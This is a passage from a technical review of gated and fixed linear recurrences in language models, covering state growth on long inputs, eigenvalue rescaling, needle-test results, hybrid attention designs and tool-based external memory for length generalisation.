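|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0.004% |
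| 0.999 | 871 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 37% |
| 0.9999 | 1,852 | 8,057 | 9,986 | 90% |

With a gate of 0.9999, the readout never receives a value above 1,852 in training, but it receives almost 10,000 on a long text. A gate of 0.99 keeps the state at 100 however long the text is, but it forgets a token within a few hundred steps. In a real model the gate varies with the input, so the size of the state depends on the gate's average over a stretch of text. Inputs of mixed sign partly cancel, so the state grows less. With the 0.9999 gate, its typical size rises from about 41 at the training length to 71 on a long text.

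The theorem in *Mamba Modulation* concerns a fixed diagonal recurrence whose eigenvalues spread evenly between λ_min and λ_max. It gives the expected squared norm at which the state settles, as a multiple of the input's:

log((1 − λ_min²) / (1 − λ_max²)) / (2(λ_max − λ_min))

This grows without limit as λ_max approaches 1. Lu and colleagues also conclude that components with eigenvalues near 0 make the state vanish, but this looks wrong, because at an eigenvalue of 0 the state equals the latest input. The formula averages λ/(1 − λ²) over the eigenvalues, whereas independent inputs with mean zero give 1/(1 − λ²). The two expressions agree when λ is near 1.

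They then plot exp(−α) for Mamba-2, where α is the magnitude of an entry of A, and find values near 1 and near 0 in every layer. The plot leaves out the step size Δ. When the model sets Δ to 0.01, a plotted value of 0.5 becomes a gate of 0.993, so more components have long memory than the plot suggests.

### Rescaling the eigenvalues

The gate is exp(−Δα), so raising either Δ or α lowers it. Earlier attempts to extend Mamba's range adjusted Δ. Lu and colleagues rescale A instead, which works better because it leaves the size of the model's writes unchanged. Raising Δ makes the writes larger, since the released Mamba code multiplies each write by Δ, as Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mamba-3*. For example, with Δ = 0.01, α = 1 and a constant input of 1, the state settles at 1.005. Doubling α lowers that to 0.505. Doubling Δ produces the same gate, and so the same loss of memory,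 but it also doubles the writes, and the state settles at 1.010.

The simplest version multiplies A by 2 or 3 in every layer, with no training. The calibrated version looks for one factor per layer, using 20 samples of the target length and leaving all other weights unchanged. This procedure comes from MambaExtend, a 2025 method that calibrates Δ. The plots label the calibrated quantity log A. Shrinking log A pulls large and small eigenvalues towards the middle, as Lu and colleagues say they want, whereas multiplying A itself moves them all in one direction. The table gives the perplexity of the 1.3-billion-parameter Mamba-2 model on PG19. LongMamba is a rival method that filters out tokens with small updates.

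| Method | 2K | 8K | 32K | 64K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 9.52 | 25.49 | 634 | 1,479 |
| LongMamba | 10.12 | 11.36 | 12.81 | 13.55 |
| A scaled by a constant | 11.12 | 12.47 | 12.85 | 13.22 |
| Δ calibrated (MambaExtend) | 4.34 | 3.44 | 14.94 | 27.50 |
| A calibrated | 4.38 | 3.44 | 4.03 | 4.72 |

Calibrating one number per layer cut perplexity by more than half even at 2K, where the model had nothing to extrapolate, so the calibrated rows may not be quite comparable with the others. Comparing the two calibrated methods with each other is safer, and A does better at 32K and 64K. Constant scaling is the clearest evidence for the mechanism, because it fits almost nothing to the data and still keeps perplexity near 13.

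Constant scaling clearly weakened memory in the older Mamba models. It raised the 1.4-billion-parameter model's perplexity at 2K from 9.67 to 44.68, although it lowered perplexity at 64K from 444 to 114. Calibrating A gave perplexities of 5.31 at 2K and 19.13 at 64K. Calibrating Δ gave lower perplexity than calibrating A up to 32K, but its perplexity at 64K was 1,648.

Calibrating A raised the average score of a 2.7-billion-parameter Mamba-2 on LongBench, a set of question-answering and other tasks on long documents, from 8.75 to 14.98. Calibrating Δ raised it to 13.60. Lu and colleagues also hid a five-digit code in long texts and trained only the scaling factors, on samples of 4,096 tokens. Scaling A did about as well as fine-tuning the whole model.

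Making a model forget faster can keep it accurate on texts longer than its training length, but so can retraining it. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu's retrained Mamba-2 stayed accurate with a larger state because its training had included states that large.

### Fixed recurrences as language models

Plain fixed recurrences perform clearly worse than gated ones on ordinary text. In Gu and Dao's ablation, a model with no input-dependent parts had a perplexity of 10.93, about 25% above full Mamba's 8.71. Making only the writes or only the reads depend on the token closed less than half of that gap in either case.

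RetNet also lies between the two extremes. Its state decays at constant rates, but each token adds a product of two vectors computed from that token. In *Gated Delta Networks*, which introduced Gated DeltaNet, Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024) trained RetNet and competing models, each with 1.3 billion parameters, on the same 100 billion tokens in sequences of 4K tokens.

| Model | Perplexity (Wikipedia text) | Common-sense questions, % | Retrieval within 2K tokens, % | LongBench |
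|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetNet (fixed decay) | 19.08 | 52.0 | 22.9 | 13.2 |
| Mamba | 17.92 | 53.1 | 21.0 | 14.6 |
| Mamba-2 | 16.56 | 54.9 | 29.8 | 13.5 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 16.42 | 55.3 | 30.6 | 16.6 |
| Transformer | 18.53 | 52.3 | 37.0 | 11.0 |

The first three columns measure general quality, since the texts fit within the training length. RetNet's perplexity is 15% above Mamba-2's, but it almost matches the transformer on common-sense questions. This seems to conflict with Lahoti and colleagues' remark that fixed models, including RetNet, noticeably underperformed transformers on language. RetNet's retrieval score is well below the transformer's, though slightly above Mamba's.

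Only the LongBench column is relevant to length, and RetNet and Mamba-2 score almost the same on it. But the scores are low, and they reflect general question-answering ability as well as the ability to handle long documents. Yang and colleagues also tested models on texts of up to 20K tokens. They plot the results and describe them as mixed, with Gated DeltaNet the most robust of the recurrent models, but they don't discuss RetNet separately.

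There seems to be no matched comparison of how much fixed and gated language models of equal size degrade beyond their training length. The state of a fixed recurrence levels off after a number of tokens set by its weights. If that number is below the training length, the state stays within the range seen in training, however long the text. The gate of a gated recurrence can stay near 1 for as long as the input keeps it there, so the range of the state depends on the text. The fixed model might therefore degrade less but also retain less information, though this is a guess from the single-component example.

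### The gates that large models use

The recurrent layers in recent large models are all gated, and they differ mainly in how finely the gate works.

| Layer | Transition for one token | Large models that use it |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2 | one number times the state | Nemotron-H, Zamba2 |
| Gated DeltaNet | one number times the DeltaNet transition | Qwen3.5, Olmo Hybrid |
| Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) | one number per component, combined with the DeltaNet transition | Kimi Linear, Kimi K3 |
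| Mamba-3 | one number times a rotation of pairs of components | none of those named here |

Most of these models also contain attention layers. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) describes several arrangements. Qwen3.5, for example, repeats a block of three Gated DeltaNet layers and one attention layer.

KDA refines Gated DeltaNet so that it can keep some components while it forgets others, and it reduces to Gated DeltaNet if all its gates are equal (*Linear Attention Architectures*, 2026). The strength of each write is still a single number. *Understanding Mamba-3 Through Oscillatory Dynamics* (2026) proves that, with the usual ranges for its parameters, KDA's transition has only real eigenvalues between 0 and 1. Repeating one token therefore can't make KDA's state alternate in exact arithmetic. Mamba-3's state can alternate because its rotation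 angle depends on the token.

The evidence on general quality is fairly good. *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) combined KDA with attention in a model with 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active per token. On MMLU-Pro, a knowledge and reasoning test with inputs of about 4K tokens, the model scored 51.0, against 47.9 for a hybrid with Gated DeltaNet and 47.2 for attention alone. Lahoti and colleagues found smaller differences between layers at 1.5 billion parameters, with perplexities of 10.35 for Mamba-3, 10.45 for Gated DeltaNet, 10.47 for Mamba-2 and 10.51 for a transformer.

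Evidence on longer texts comes mostly from "needle" tests, in which a model must repeat, when asked, one item hidden in a text. The item is a passkey in repetitive filler text, or a number or long random identifier in essays. Lahoti and colleagues trained their models on sequences of 2,048 tokens, and all the pure models below scored at least 99% on the passkey test at that length. The next table gives accuracy in per cent at 4,096 tokens. The hybrids have one attention layer for every five recurrent ones.

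| Model | Passkey | Number | Identifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mamba-2 | 62.0 | 11.8 | 13.4 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 99.8 | 49.8 | 34.2 |
| Mamba-3 | 88.2 | 50.6 | 34.2 |
| Mamba-2 hybrid | 3.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gated DeltaNet hybrid | 71.4 | 60.2 | 24.0 |
| Mamba-3 hybrid | 36.2 | 9.4 | 8.8 |
| Mamba-3 hybrid, extra normalisation | 100 | 96.0 | 56.8 |

Among the pure models, both newer layers extrapolate much better than Mamba-2. The rotation may not be the reason for Mamba-3's improvement, because the design also changed how tokens enter the state and added normalisation and constant terms. The effect of the rotation is clear only on small formal tasks where models train on short sequences and are tested on longer ones. On one of these tasks, parity, Mamba-3 scored 100% with its rotations and 2.3% without them, on a scale where guessing scores zero.

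Yang and colleagues' needle tests, on models trained at 4K, show how well a gate keeps information and how well it clears it. In the passkey test, where little is worth storing, DeltaNet without a gate still scored 98.8% at 8K, while Gated DeltaNet scored 91.8% and Mamba-2 30.4%. Mamba-2 scored only 65.4% even at 4K, its training length, so it fails partly because of poor memory. With a number hidden in essays, the ungated DeltaNet had dropped to 18.6% by 4K, while Gated DeltaNet scored 92.2%, because essays fill the state with material that only a gate can clear. But at 8K, Gated DeltaNet also fell, to 29.6%.

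The largest single change in Lahoti and colleagues' table comes from adding a normalisation step, which divides the recurrence's output by its overall size. This raised the Mamba-3 hybrid's score on the passkey test from 36.2% to 100%. The result fits the explanation that an oversized state causes the failures, since normalisation gives later layers values of a familiar size, but Lahoti and colleagues did not test that explanation. They describe the drop in retrieval within the training length as slight, although the score on one of six datasets fell from 65.9 to 52.4.

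### Adding attention

Hybrids use attention to get around the fixed size of the recurrent state. In *Expressivity-Efficiency Tradeoffs for Hybrid Sequence Models*, Cooper, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2026) study tasks in which a small control value, possibly set long ago, decides which item to fetch from a recent passage. They prove that a purely recurrent model needs a state proportional to the length of that passage, because it can't predict which item it will need. A model with only sliding-window attention needs a window that reaches back to the control value. A small hybrid needs neither the large state nor the long window. In the paper's version of selective copying, the recurrence acts as a flip-flop that remembers the most recent number token, and attention uses that number to look back to the right place. In experiments, hybrids matched pure models with up to six times as many parameters.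 After training on short examples, they beat pure transformers by about ten percentage points on long ones.

How well a layer performs alone predicts little about how well it performs in a hybrid. In *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025), Gated DeltaNet had the best general quality of the pure models at 340 million parameters, but a hybrid with another gated layer, HGRN2, beat it by 1.2 points. On the needle test, which measures performance on long inputs, Mamba-2 scored 62.0% alone but 3.2% in a hybrid. The nonlinear M²RNN also helps most when combined with other layers. Mishra and colleagues found that replacing a single layer of a Gated DeltaNet hybrid with M²RNN raised LongBench scores by up to 8 points.

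The largest model of this type is Kimi K3, which Kimi (2026) lists with 2.8 trillion parameters and a context window of a million tokens. Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, counts 69 KDA layers and 24 attention layers. Its November 2026 successor, K3.1 Pro, keeps the KDA layers but limits each query in the 24 attention layers to 2,048 selected positions.

K3 also limits how fast its gates can forget. According to *Kimi K3*, arxiviq's summary of the technical report, the logarithm of each gate can't fall below −5, so the gate keeps at least e^(−5), or 0.7%, of a component at each token. The limit is there because the training algorithm divides by products of gates within blocks of 16 tokens. It keeps those products above e^(−80), about 10^(−35), which the 16-bit format can still represent. The gate alone therefore can't perform the exact reset used in the flip-flop constructions.

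None of this isolates what the gate contributes on long inputs. Moonshot AI's *Kimi Linear* scores 84.3 at 128K tokens on RULER, a long-context benchmark, according to its project page. The model's attention layers can look up old tokens directly, so the score is weak evidence of how much the KDA layers remember.

### Keeping the memory outside the model

Another way round a fixed-size state is to give the model a tool that stores text for it. *To Infinity and Beyond* (Malach, Saremi and colleagues at Apple, ICLR 2026) first proves why a model with fixed memory needs one. The proof covers tasks, such as adding long numbers, sorting or repairing code, where the smallest set of answers that carries a share α of the probability grows without limit as the problem gets larger. For any model with a fixed-size state, there is then a problem size beyond which its error rate is at least 1 − α. For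 addition of random numbers, α can be arbitrarily small, so the error rate approaches 1 as the numbers get longer.

The proof uses the same counting argument as the copying bound. Writing out its reasoning doesn't help the model, because the model processes that text through the same state. A single tool call doesn't help either, because its result must pass through the state before the answer begins. The theorem covers fixed and gated recurrences, LSTMs and sliding-window attention.

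The limit disappears if the model can call the tool any number of times. Malach and colleagues use an external memory with a pointer that moves one cell at a time, like the tape of a Turing machine. The model only has to learn the machine's table, which gives the next action for each combination of machine state and symbol. The table is finite, so training on short problems can cover almost all of it, and the same table works at every length. They prove this for a simple learner that matches strings against its training data, not for gradient descent.

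The models trained on worked examples that contained the tool calls. To add 123 and 45, the model reads 3 and 5 through two pointers, notes "8,0" for digit 8 and carry 0, and moves both pointers left. It repeats this for the remaining digits, then reads its notes back and writes out 168. After training on numbers of up to five digits, Mamba and an LSTM added numbers of 1,000 digits without error, while the transformers failed to extrapolate. Versions without the tool, or with a single call, generalised little or not at all to longer numbers.

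The next table covers four other tasks. Training used numbers of up to 10 digits, logic circuits of up to 10 nodes and Tower of Hanoi puzzles of up to 8 disks. Each cell gives the largest size at which accuracy was at least 5%, and the accuracy at that size.

| Model | Multiply by 1 digit | Multiply by 1 or 2 digits, tested on 2 | Logic circuit | Tower of Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 1,000 (100%) | 1,000 (100%) | 1,000 (98%) | 12 (49%) |
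| LSTM | 500 (100%) | 100 (100%) | 1,000 (100%) | 8 (100%) |
| GRU | 500 (100%) | 100 (100%) | 1,000 (100%) | 8 (100%) |
| Pythia (transformer) | 20 (79%) | 14 (12%) | 1,000 (5%) | 8 (100%) |
| Sliding-window transformer | 13 (25%) | 20 (33%) | 500 (9%) | 8 (100%) |

The Hanoi scores come from the best of several runs, and the length of a solution grows exponentially with the number of disks.

A 1,000-digit addition is a far longer sequence than any in training, yet Mamba did not drift as the language models of Lu and colleagues did. This is probably because each step needs only two digits, a carry and the current stage of the procedure, and later steps overwrite all of them, so no quantity in the state has to grow. The LSTM also succeeded, so the benefit isn't specific to gated linear recurrences. The experiments did not include a fixed linear recurrence.

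Malach and colleagues also fine-tuned two pretrained 1.4-billion-parameter models, Mamba and the transformer Pythia, to repair a bug by passing a variable through a chain of Python files. They trained on codebases of up to 16 files and sequences of up to 8,192 tokens. When the models learned from an existing coding agent, Pythia did better on small codebases, getting over 90% correct. On codebases larger than those in training, Mamba kept much more of its accuracy than Pythia, but only if it had learned to run the code, edit a few files and run it again. A Mamba trained to print every file once and then write all the edits failed on large codebases, as the theorem predicts for a single tool call.
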